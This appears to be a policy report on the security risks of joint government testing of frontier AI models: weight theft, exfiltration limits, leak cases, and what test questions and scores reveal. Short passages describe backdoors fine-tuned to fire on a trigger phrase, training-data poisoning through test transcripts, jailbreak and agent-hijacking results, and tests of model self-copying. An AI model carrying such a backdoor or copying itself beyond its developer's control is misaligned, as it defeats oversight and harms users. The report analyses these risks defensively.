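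Hiding a model's reasoning directly reduces what a copier can learn, but it also removes some of the best evidence of why the model failed or whether it noticed the test. O'Shei makes a similar complaint for ordinary users, for whom the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Summaries are a compromise, though they may leave out the remark testers were looking for. Some of the new defences would interfere with tests in less obvious ways. For example, if a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's service now drops the reasoning that followed it, so testers would lose that reasoning if they reran a task from the middle with one detail changed.

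Vetting testers works best against companies that hide behind resellers. The host of a joint test would know each tester's name and employer, and could refuse anyone who works for a competing developer. This might exclude people who are unusually good at elicitation, since developers employ many of them. Vetting also can't stop a government from passing the transcripts to its own companies after the test. An American developer that believes the advisory's judgement about the Chinese government would put little trust in a promise not to do so.

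Finally, the developer could change the model's outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. Doing this to testers would ruin the test, because the score would describe the altered answers and not the model. But Carlini and colleagues showed that a developer could add small amounts of random noise that make a model look wider than it is without noticeably changing its predictions. They made the smallest version of GPT-2, which is 768 numbers wide, appear to be 1,024 wide. A host could do this in a joint test and still get meaningful results, provided it told the testers and they could check that the answers were otherwise the same.

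## Could testers steal the weights or tamper with the model?

A stolen copy of the weights would be worth far more than a collection of answers because it is the whole model. Testers who only send queries from outside have no direct route to the weights file. Some tests need more access, and the risk of theft grows if that access brings testers closer to the developer's own computers. Testers who receive a copy to run already have the weights.

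### From queries to a copy

With query access, the tester receives only text, and the weights stay on the developer's server. To steal them, the tester would have to break into the server like any other attacker, and an ordinary account would help only a little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes query access as typical of current outside evaluations.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that deeper access creates more opportunities for theft and tampering. But a deep test doesn't always require handing over the weights. A developer can build an interface through which testers read the model's internal calculations or fine-tune it while the file stays on the developer's server. Other arrangements expose more:

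| Arrangement | What dishonest testers could do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | Keep the answers or share the account | Named users, query limits, logs |
| Account on an internal system | Copy any file the account can open and look for a way to others | Minimum permissions, automatic expiry, a record of every action |
| Site visit | Read screens, overhear conversations, leave a device behind | Escorts, screening of visitors, a ban on personal devices |
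| Testers' own software on the host's computers | Copy or alter whatever the software can reach | Code review, a separate machine, limits on outbound data |
| A copy of the weights | Keep the model, change it or pass it on | Very few after delivery, unless a secure enclave keeps the file unreadable |

Charnock and colleagues borrow many of these safeguards from audits in other industries. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and expect the safeguards to manage most of the risk. That is reasonable for independent evaluators, who would lose their business if a client caught them stealing. But a foreign government's testers might be acting on orders. A non-disclosure agreement would hardly deter them, though technical limits such as expiring accounts would still work.

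Sending a copy of the model abroad is the hardest arrangement to secure. The host's own security no longer protects the weights, because a thief can go after the less protected copy instead. If the copy is held in a rival's government institute, that country's intelligence services may be able to get it without breaking in.

### How secure are the developers?

The usual terms for this question come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), and defines a security level to match each.

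| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Example of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A log of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
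| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Limits on outbound data, built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete isolation from outside networks, except where the model serves customers |

A dishonest tester from a major power doesn't fit neatly into this scale, because they would have some of an insider's access, which SL3 is meant to handle, and a state's resources, which call for SL4 or SL5. RAND's list of 38 ways to reach the weights includes bribery, planted job candidates and "organizationally approved access". Its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Foreign testers with that access would add to the number.

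The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", so the best available figure is an outside estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is good enough against criminals but not against a determined state. The essay notes that Anthropic had adopted some measures closer to SL4 by February 2026. The company allowed only approved programs to run and limited outbound data, though it did this through network settings rather than hardware.

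In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still treat it as a goal for 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and several years. Their draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against the strongest adversaries "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

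Attackers are also improving. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, and suggests that AI is probably speeding up the work. A company that reached SL3 by 2024 standards may now be easier to break into.

If the SL3 estimate is right, an American developer's weights would be vulnerable to China's best hackers even if Chinese testers were kept out. Letting testers in would make theft slightly easier if they only sent queries from outside, and much easier if their software ran next to the weights.

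The draft SL5 standard suggests what a cautious host would demand. Anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort in areas where protected models are handled, and even cleared staff would work in pairs. The computers holding the weights would run only code that the developer had tested and digitally signed. A foreign team could still bring its own software, but the host would have to examine all of it first.

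### How long does it take to move a terabyte?

The weights of leading models were already reaching terabytes in 2024, according to RAND, and their size makes them easier to guard than a password or a page of notes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if a data centre limits outbound data to 10 gigabytes, no attack can steal more than that through its network.

A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of a link gives the shortest time the file could take to leave. For comparison, the last column is for the text of the American cyber test of o1, at the test's upper limit of 40 million tokens, or about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token.

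| Speed of the link | One-terabyte model | Text of the cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Under a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 13 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 21 minutes |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 36 hours |

On a fast link, a thief could copy the whole model within about an hour. At 10 kilobits per second, the testers could still receive all their text in a day and a half, but copying the model would take decades. Closing the link after the test also limits how much a thief can take. In one week, a link of 1 megabit per second can carry at most 76 gigabytes, less than 8% of the model file.

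RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Much of the disruption comes from serving customers. At the same four bytes per token, the text in Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges with Claude would total roughly 600 gigabytes, so a service of that size can't set its total limit far below the size of a model. A joint test has only a handful of users and could run on its own slow link.

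The limit has to be physical, because an intruder who controls the computers could switch off a limit set in software. Even a physical limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk, and an intruder could shorten the times in the table by storing each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file. Thiergart and colleagues would require their strictest sites to move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks, but they concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

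A cap on data does not protect short secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some research methods in a brief conversation or pick them up from a screen. A team visiting a laboratory might therefore learn something valuable without touching a computer.

### What do the known cases show?

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded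 the files to his own computer.

The documents described the chips and software that Google uses to train its models. They could have helped someone build a supercomputer, but the published accounts mention no stolen weights.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found that the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in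 prison and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

The case shows that a person with legitimate access can keep copying documents for almost a year, which is a good reason to give testers accounts that open very few files and expire quickly. It is weak evidence of how a foreign tester would behave, because Ding had been an employee for years and wanted to start a business, and the prosecution failed to prove that he meant to help the Chinese state.

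The second case is closer to a joint test because it began with access given to an outside organisation. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a restricted group of about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group were using the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, using information from an earlier leak at another company. They reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

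The report describes people using the model, not copying its weights, although the headline uses the word "leaked". Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, concluded that China must already have gained access too, but the only evidence he offered was the ease of this breach.

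The incident does show that vetting an organisation is not enough if its members can share their access. In a joint test, a government's hackers could use a tester's account to access a restricted model until the developer noticed and blocked the account.

Model weights have leaked through authorized recipients before. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online. Mistral, a French developer, blamed an employee of one of its early customers. Each leak required only one careless or disloyal person with authorized access, not an intelligence service.

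There appears to be no public case of a government tester stealing a model. None appears among the leaks RAND cites or the security lapses listed in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This is only mildly reassuring, because testers have had little opportunity. The known government tests have been between friendly countries, and the companies' accounts of them don't mention handing over weights. A successful theft might also stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

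### Tampering with the model or the tools

Testers who can fine-tune a model could also train in a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it reads a certain phrase. This would harm customers only if the altered version ended up in the product. The developer can prevent that by letting testers change a separate copy and deleting that copy afterwards. It can also compare the original file's digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file, before and after the test. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprint will almost certainly be different.

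Test prompts can do lasting damage if the developer later trains on the transcripts, because a hostile tester could have filled them with examples meant to teach bad behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues would keep all outside data in isolation until automated checks and human reviewers had cleared it. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such material from a skilled adversary. A host that doesn't need the transcripts for training can leave them out of its training data.

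Shared testing software puts both sides at risk. The program that runs a test often holds the passwords for the accounts it uses. If two governments write it together and install it on their own networks, either could hide a flaw that gives it access to the other's computers or falsifies results. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival helping to build tools for checking an agreement could insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance.

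The same risk arises when one country writes the software and others use it. In the Network's pilot test, the institutes used Britain's Inspect software and the Moonshot platform from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Friendly governments may accept each other's programs after a routine check, but rivals would want to examine every line of code.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code for verification tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. The same approach would suit testing software. Each government's specialists could read the published code and then build the program from it themselves, since a ready-made version might contain code that wasn't published. The test questions can stay in separate private files, so publishing the program wouldn't reveal them.

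Open code makes sabotage harder to hide, but reviewers miss things. Anyone can inspect OpenSSL, a free program that protects much of the internet's traffic. RAND notes that OpenSSL still had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and that attackers had reportedly exploited one of the most famous, Heartbleed, for months before it was disclosed in 2014. Heartbleed was a programming mistake, but a competent saboteur would try to make a deliberate flaw look like one.

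The two sides should therefore assume that the review will miss at least one flaw. They could run the testing software on a computer that holds nothing else of value and can reach the model only by sending queries. A hidden flaw might then spoil the results or reveal the questions, but it would not give direct access to the weights. Each side could also rerun some of the tasks with software it wrote itself to catch falsified scores.

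## What do test results and test questions give away?

A joint test passes on information even if the weights stay secure and nobody trains a model on the answers. The scores describe the host's models, and the questions show what the testers know and worry about. Guest and Williams (2024) call the host's problem "unintended capabilities disclosure" in *Topics for track IIs*, a paper on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The term refers to information about a country's offensive or dual-use AI abilities getting out against its government's wishes.

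### What scores show about the host

A published assessment of a Chinese model shows how much a foreign government can learn from test results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described Moonshot's new model a week after its release. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

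A reader learns that Kimi K3 is weaker and at what stage its attacks fail. Chinese testers could learn the same about an American model that nobody outside the company had seen. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each used internally for months before release. Outsiders can measure the public version but have to guess how far ahead the internal one is, which a single test of the internal version would show.

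The American government has published a comparison of this kind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had first offered only to selected organisations. CAISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards off. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the comparison. On a separate set of hacking challenges, it did no better than GPT-5.5. Any reader can therefore see that the restricted model was better at building exploits but not at every cyber skill.

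Test results can also show an attacker how to get around a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that had it develop an exploit as an agent. Such results soon go out of date if the developer runs the model on its own servers and fixes the fault, as OpenAI did within a day for ChatGPT Agent. Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

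A government needs several results over time to measure the pace of progress. CAISI combines scores from different tests on one scale, where a model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber skills. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. In April, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Two estimates for different companies' models can't show whether the gap is closing, but a regular series could.

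Such estimates don't require much testing. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the scale using ExploitBench alone, though with a wider margin of error than for the other models. A small joint test of unreleased models, repeated once or twice a year, might show a rival whether a country's laboratories were speeding up.

Guest and Williams point out that people can reveal information before any test takes place. If a developer starts red teaming for a particular ability, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models are close to having it. Some testing advice is only useful for very capable models, so anyone who offers it implies that they have one. These clues are weaker than a test score, because the developer may just be cautious.

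### What questions show about the testers

A question about weapons may contain facts that an adversary doesn't have, and the marking scheme usually contains more. Even a question without its answer shows which step the testers consider difficult. Suppose a government asks a model to take over a particular make of controller used in water treatment plants. The model's developer can guess that the government's own plants use that controller, or that the government's hackers have studied it. If the marking scheme gives extra points for an attack that leaves no trace in a certain log, the developer may infer that the defenders depend on that log.

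The developer can also learn from what the testers miss. If it already knows of ten ways to get past its safeguards and the testers find four, the six they missed show where their methods fall short. A developer working with its government's intelligence services could even plant a flaw to see whether the testers notice it.

The United States has faced this problem in testing models from its own companies. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

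After a year of red teaming, the NNSA wanted Anthropic to benefit from the findings without learning the secrets behind them. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept its classification low enough to share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. The company couldn't show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial ones from example prompts that the agency supplied, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. In early tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, although in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

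Anthropic found exchanging information harder than the engineering, even though both sides were American and wanted the same result. The NNSA could protect its questions by doing the red teaming in a secure environment. For a rival government to do the same, the model would have to run on computers that government controls, which few developers would accept. But the second stage could be useful to rivals, because it let the NNSA improve a company's safeguards without showing the company the classified tests.

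### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, extended classified testing to cyber skills. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not require developers to get a licence or submit a model.

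The order doesn't explain why the benchmark should be secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an outside analysis, attributes the secrecy to a concern that published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive cyber operations. That explanation makes sense. If the threshold were the ability to break into a certain type of network within a day, publishing it would show attackers roughly what the government thinks that network can withstand.

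The secrecy extends well beyond the questions and thresholds. The framework was finished by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Semafor compared this secrecy unfavourably with the approval of medicines and cars, where the methods are public, but suspected that the government didn't yet have much to hide. In September, a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, which Marcus considered only a very partial disclosure (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The danger of exposing cyber operations is a good reason to hide test questions, but a much weaker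 reason to hide the names of the companies or the rules for protecting their models.

American officials could hardly use this benchmark in a test with China. They would need other questions, probably from CAISI, now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security.

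### Did CAISI stop publishing its results?

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The story, summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. They named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible, and expected CAISI to keep testing internally. The instruction reportedly came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in its comment to the newspaper.

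On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

If there was a complete pause, it lasted about five weeks. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. NIST's list of the centre's publications also has a later entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. All three models are Chinese, as were those in the earlier model reports on the list that carry CAISI's name. The last report devoted to an American model was on the o1 test of December 2024, long before the order, so the list can't show whether the order stopped any reports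 on American models. CAISI has not kept all American results secret, since its report on GLM-5.2 contains the scores for Mythos Preview.

### Why are elicitation techniques sensitive?

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on high school math competition problems, it added a short instruction that Z.ai had published. The instruction tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer, and then its confidence as a percentage. Without this instruction, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

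That instruction contains no mathematics and doesn't need to be secret. But if a similar one raised a model's success at breaking into computers from 30% to 40%, anyone who saw it could immediately get the same improvement from a model they already had, without any training. Good methods for measuring an offensive skill therefore also help produce it.

For this reason, Guest and Williams separate two kinds of test. They would avoid giving a rival the details of tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. They worry less about sharing tests for "evasive" abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, because a rival could hardly use such an ability as a weapon. But they acknowledge that techniques for testing whether a model can act alone may also help someone build a more capable agent.

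Much general advice on elicitation is already public. The Network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026, explains how to improve elicitation step by step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the specific prompts, tools and training examples that get the most out of a model on a dangerous task remain sensitive.

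### What would experts share?

Several experts have sorted information by how safely governments could share it, but for different recipients. Guest and Williams wrote about talks between rivals. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) are about sharing within a group of mostly friendly governments. The Canadian institute's advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, 2026) covers three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the model's developer.

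Thurnherr's method is the simplest to apply. She asks whether the information belongs to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it with the whole Network. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold it or share it only with a trusted ally. They decide unclear cases one by one. The table uses her three levels and adds the other experts' advice.

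| Sensitivity | Kind of information | What the experts advise |
|---|---|---|
| Low | How an institute works, definitions of AI incidents | Thurnherr, Adan and colleagues: share across the Network |
| Low | General testing software, standards for which models to test and for what | Thurnherr, Adan and colleagues: share across the Network |
| Low to medium | Methods of testing for evasive abilities | Guest and Williams: suitable for talks between rivals, with some care |
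| Medium | Results for released models | Thurnherr: decide case by case. ISED: publish with the test conditions and margins of error |
| Medium | Forecasts of abilities and risks | Thurnherr: decide case by case. Guest and Williams: avoid drawing on unreleased models |
| Medium | Ordinary test questions | ISED: keep a large share private so that developers can't train on them |
| High | Questions on weapons or cyberattacks | ISED: only for vetted recipients who need them |
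| High | Working methods of defeating safeguards | ISED: only for the developer and trusted public bodies |
| High | Elicitation of offensive abilities | Guest and Williams: avoid with rivals. Adan and colleagues: national security methods perhaps only for existing intelligence partners |
| High | Results for unreleased models, access to them, weights | Thurnherr: not for the Network, though perhaps for a trusted ally |

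The agreement among the four papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guest helped write two of them, and Adan and colleagues adapted their list of safe topics from an early version of Thurnherr's. All four are also expert opinions, and none measures the harm any disclosure has done. Still, the Canadian institute starts from a different position, that evaluators should be as open as possible, and it also protects test questions about weapons and methods of defeating safeguards.

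It recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators describe the material they withhold. For a set of weapons questions, they might explain how they wrote and checked the questions and give some harmless invented examples. CAISI did something similar for its private cyber test, reporting that the test had 30 requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading defences. In a joint test, this would let a rival judge roughly what a score means, but the rival would have to trust that the hidden questions were fair.

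Test results can also become less sensitive over time. Thurnherr would withhold pre-release results from the Network but would consider sharing them once the model was public. Test questions can lose their value if a developer saves them from a joint test and trains its next model on them. The model may then score well without having gained the ability they test, and the testers will have to write new questions.

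## How much would joint testing add to spying and open publication?

A joint test gives a rival an advantage only if it reveals something the rival hasn't already learned from published material, ordinary use of the model or spying. For the United States, a joint test of a published Chinese model would probably add little, because American testers can download the model and test it themselves. A Chinese tester given access to an unreleased American model could learn much more.

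### What can a government learn on its own?

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and system cards (the documents on abilities and safety that developers publish with a model) | Methods and scores the developer is willing to publish | Unflattering results, most unreleased models |
| Ordinary use | What the released product does with its safeguards on | Abilities the safeguards block, internal versions |
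| Downloadable weights | Almost anything about how that model behaves | How the developer trained it, and what comes next |
| Hiring a rival's staff | Know-how, including which approaches failed | Anything that happened after they left |
| Cyber intrusion | Internal test reports, plans, possibly weights | Whatever the intruder can't reach or doesn't understand |
| Human spies | Explanations, intentions, disagreements among managers | Precise measurements, unless the spy can copy documents |
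| Joint test | Agreed abilities of the version supplied, under known conditions | Any model or ability the host leaves out |

Published material is the easiest source to obtain, but developers choose what goes into it. DeepSeek's own results made its V4 Pro model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

The difference came largely from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them used non-public questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's figures weren't necessarily false, and CAISI reproduced its GPQA result. But an analyst who relied on the company's figures would have misjudged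 the gap by about six months.

Developers may also publish nothing on the abilities that matter most to safety testers. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber skills, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

Secret sources could fill these gaps. An intruder who found a developer's internal test reports might get the same scores that a joint test would produce, and a human source could explain what the developer planned to do about them. How often this happens is not public, and the published accounts of Linwei Ding's theft from Google mention no test results. Neither government reveals what its spies have obtained, so outsiders can't estimate with much confidence how much joint testing of a closed model would add.

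### How do outsiders test Chinese models?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and American and British institutes test them without asking their developers. To test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to either company's service, so the developers had no log of its questions. CAISI warns that those services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

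| Models and date of test | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, published September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Eight benchmarks of ability, plus a censorship test in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
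| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | A test of building exploits and a simulated network attack | Far behind the best American models in cyber skills |

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security and politics as well as ability. It reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

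These findings came with a political message. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the centre's duties include assessing "adversary AI systems". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but Chinese officials considering a joint test would have to expect Washington to use the results in the same way.

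CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had more mixed results. The model solved 40% of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems. Its answers matched about 26% of the Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English.

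For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI turned the scores into an estimate of time. It used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance that a model solves a task = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. To estimate the lag, CAISI compared V4 Pro with earlier American models of similar ability.

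Britain did its own tests, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

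Both institutes compared GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although they used different tasks. Their agreement is good evidence that outsiders can measure an open-weight model without its developer's help. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the models slightly, because it didn't look for the prompts and settings that work best for them. A developer could supply those in a joint test, but the improvement would probably be small compared with what testers already get from the weights.

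### What happens when the weights aren't available?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on 23 July. They ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further on average in the simulated network attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

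UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 the same way as the other open models once the weights were out. Moonshot released them under a custom licence that lets others run the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By the end of October, UK AISI's blog had no follow-up on the model.

Even a short delay in publishing weights can therefore limit what a foreign institute learns at first. Z.ai also released its next model, GLM-5.3, before publishing the weights, according to NIST. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights altogether, joint testing would become much more valuable to the United States.

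Chinese laboratories have commercial reasons to keep publishing their models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips. When a laboratory publishes a model, outside companies can use their own computers to run it for customers. But this incentive would weaken if Chinese companies had enough chips, and Beijing could also limit foreign access to the models for security reasons.

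### What could a Chinese tester gain?

The strongest American models are closed. The American government can test many of them before release under CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Chinese testers have no such agreement. They could download gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but it solved only 49.5% of the Cybench challenges in CAISI's tests, far fewer than GPT-5 did.

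Chinese analysts can still learn a lot about American models from open publications. UK AISI has published evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the reports on Chinese models also contain American scores. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that the top American models in the Kimi K3 assessment averaged 76.2%. The assessment didn't name them, but Mythos Preview had scored only 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report six days earlier. A reader could infer that some American models were now much better than Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not which ones.

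Chinese companies can also use fake accounts to collect a model's answers, as the distillation campaigns showed, but this works less well when the model isn't on general sale. In 2026, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos models after new American export controls, according to the news site DIGIT.

If each country offered one model for testing, the exchange could therefore be very uneven. Americans testing a published Chinese model would mostly repeat work they can already do, while Chinese testers would gain access to an unreleased American model that they could not otherwise lawfully examine. It would be fairer if both models were unreleased. If both were published, as Llama 3.1 was in the Network's pilot, neither side would risk or learn much.

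### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose an analyst wants to estimate the score a rival's model would get on a cyber test marked out of 100. Before seeing any evidence, the analyst makes an estimate with a standard deviation of 10, so the true score should be within 10 points of it about two times in three. Public evidence then provides an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 5.

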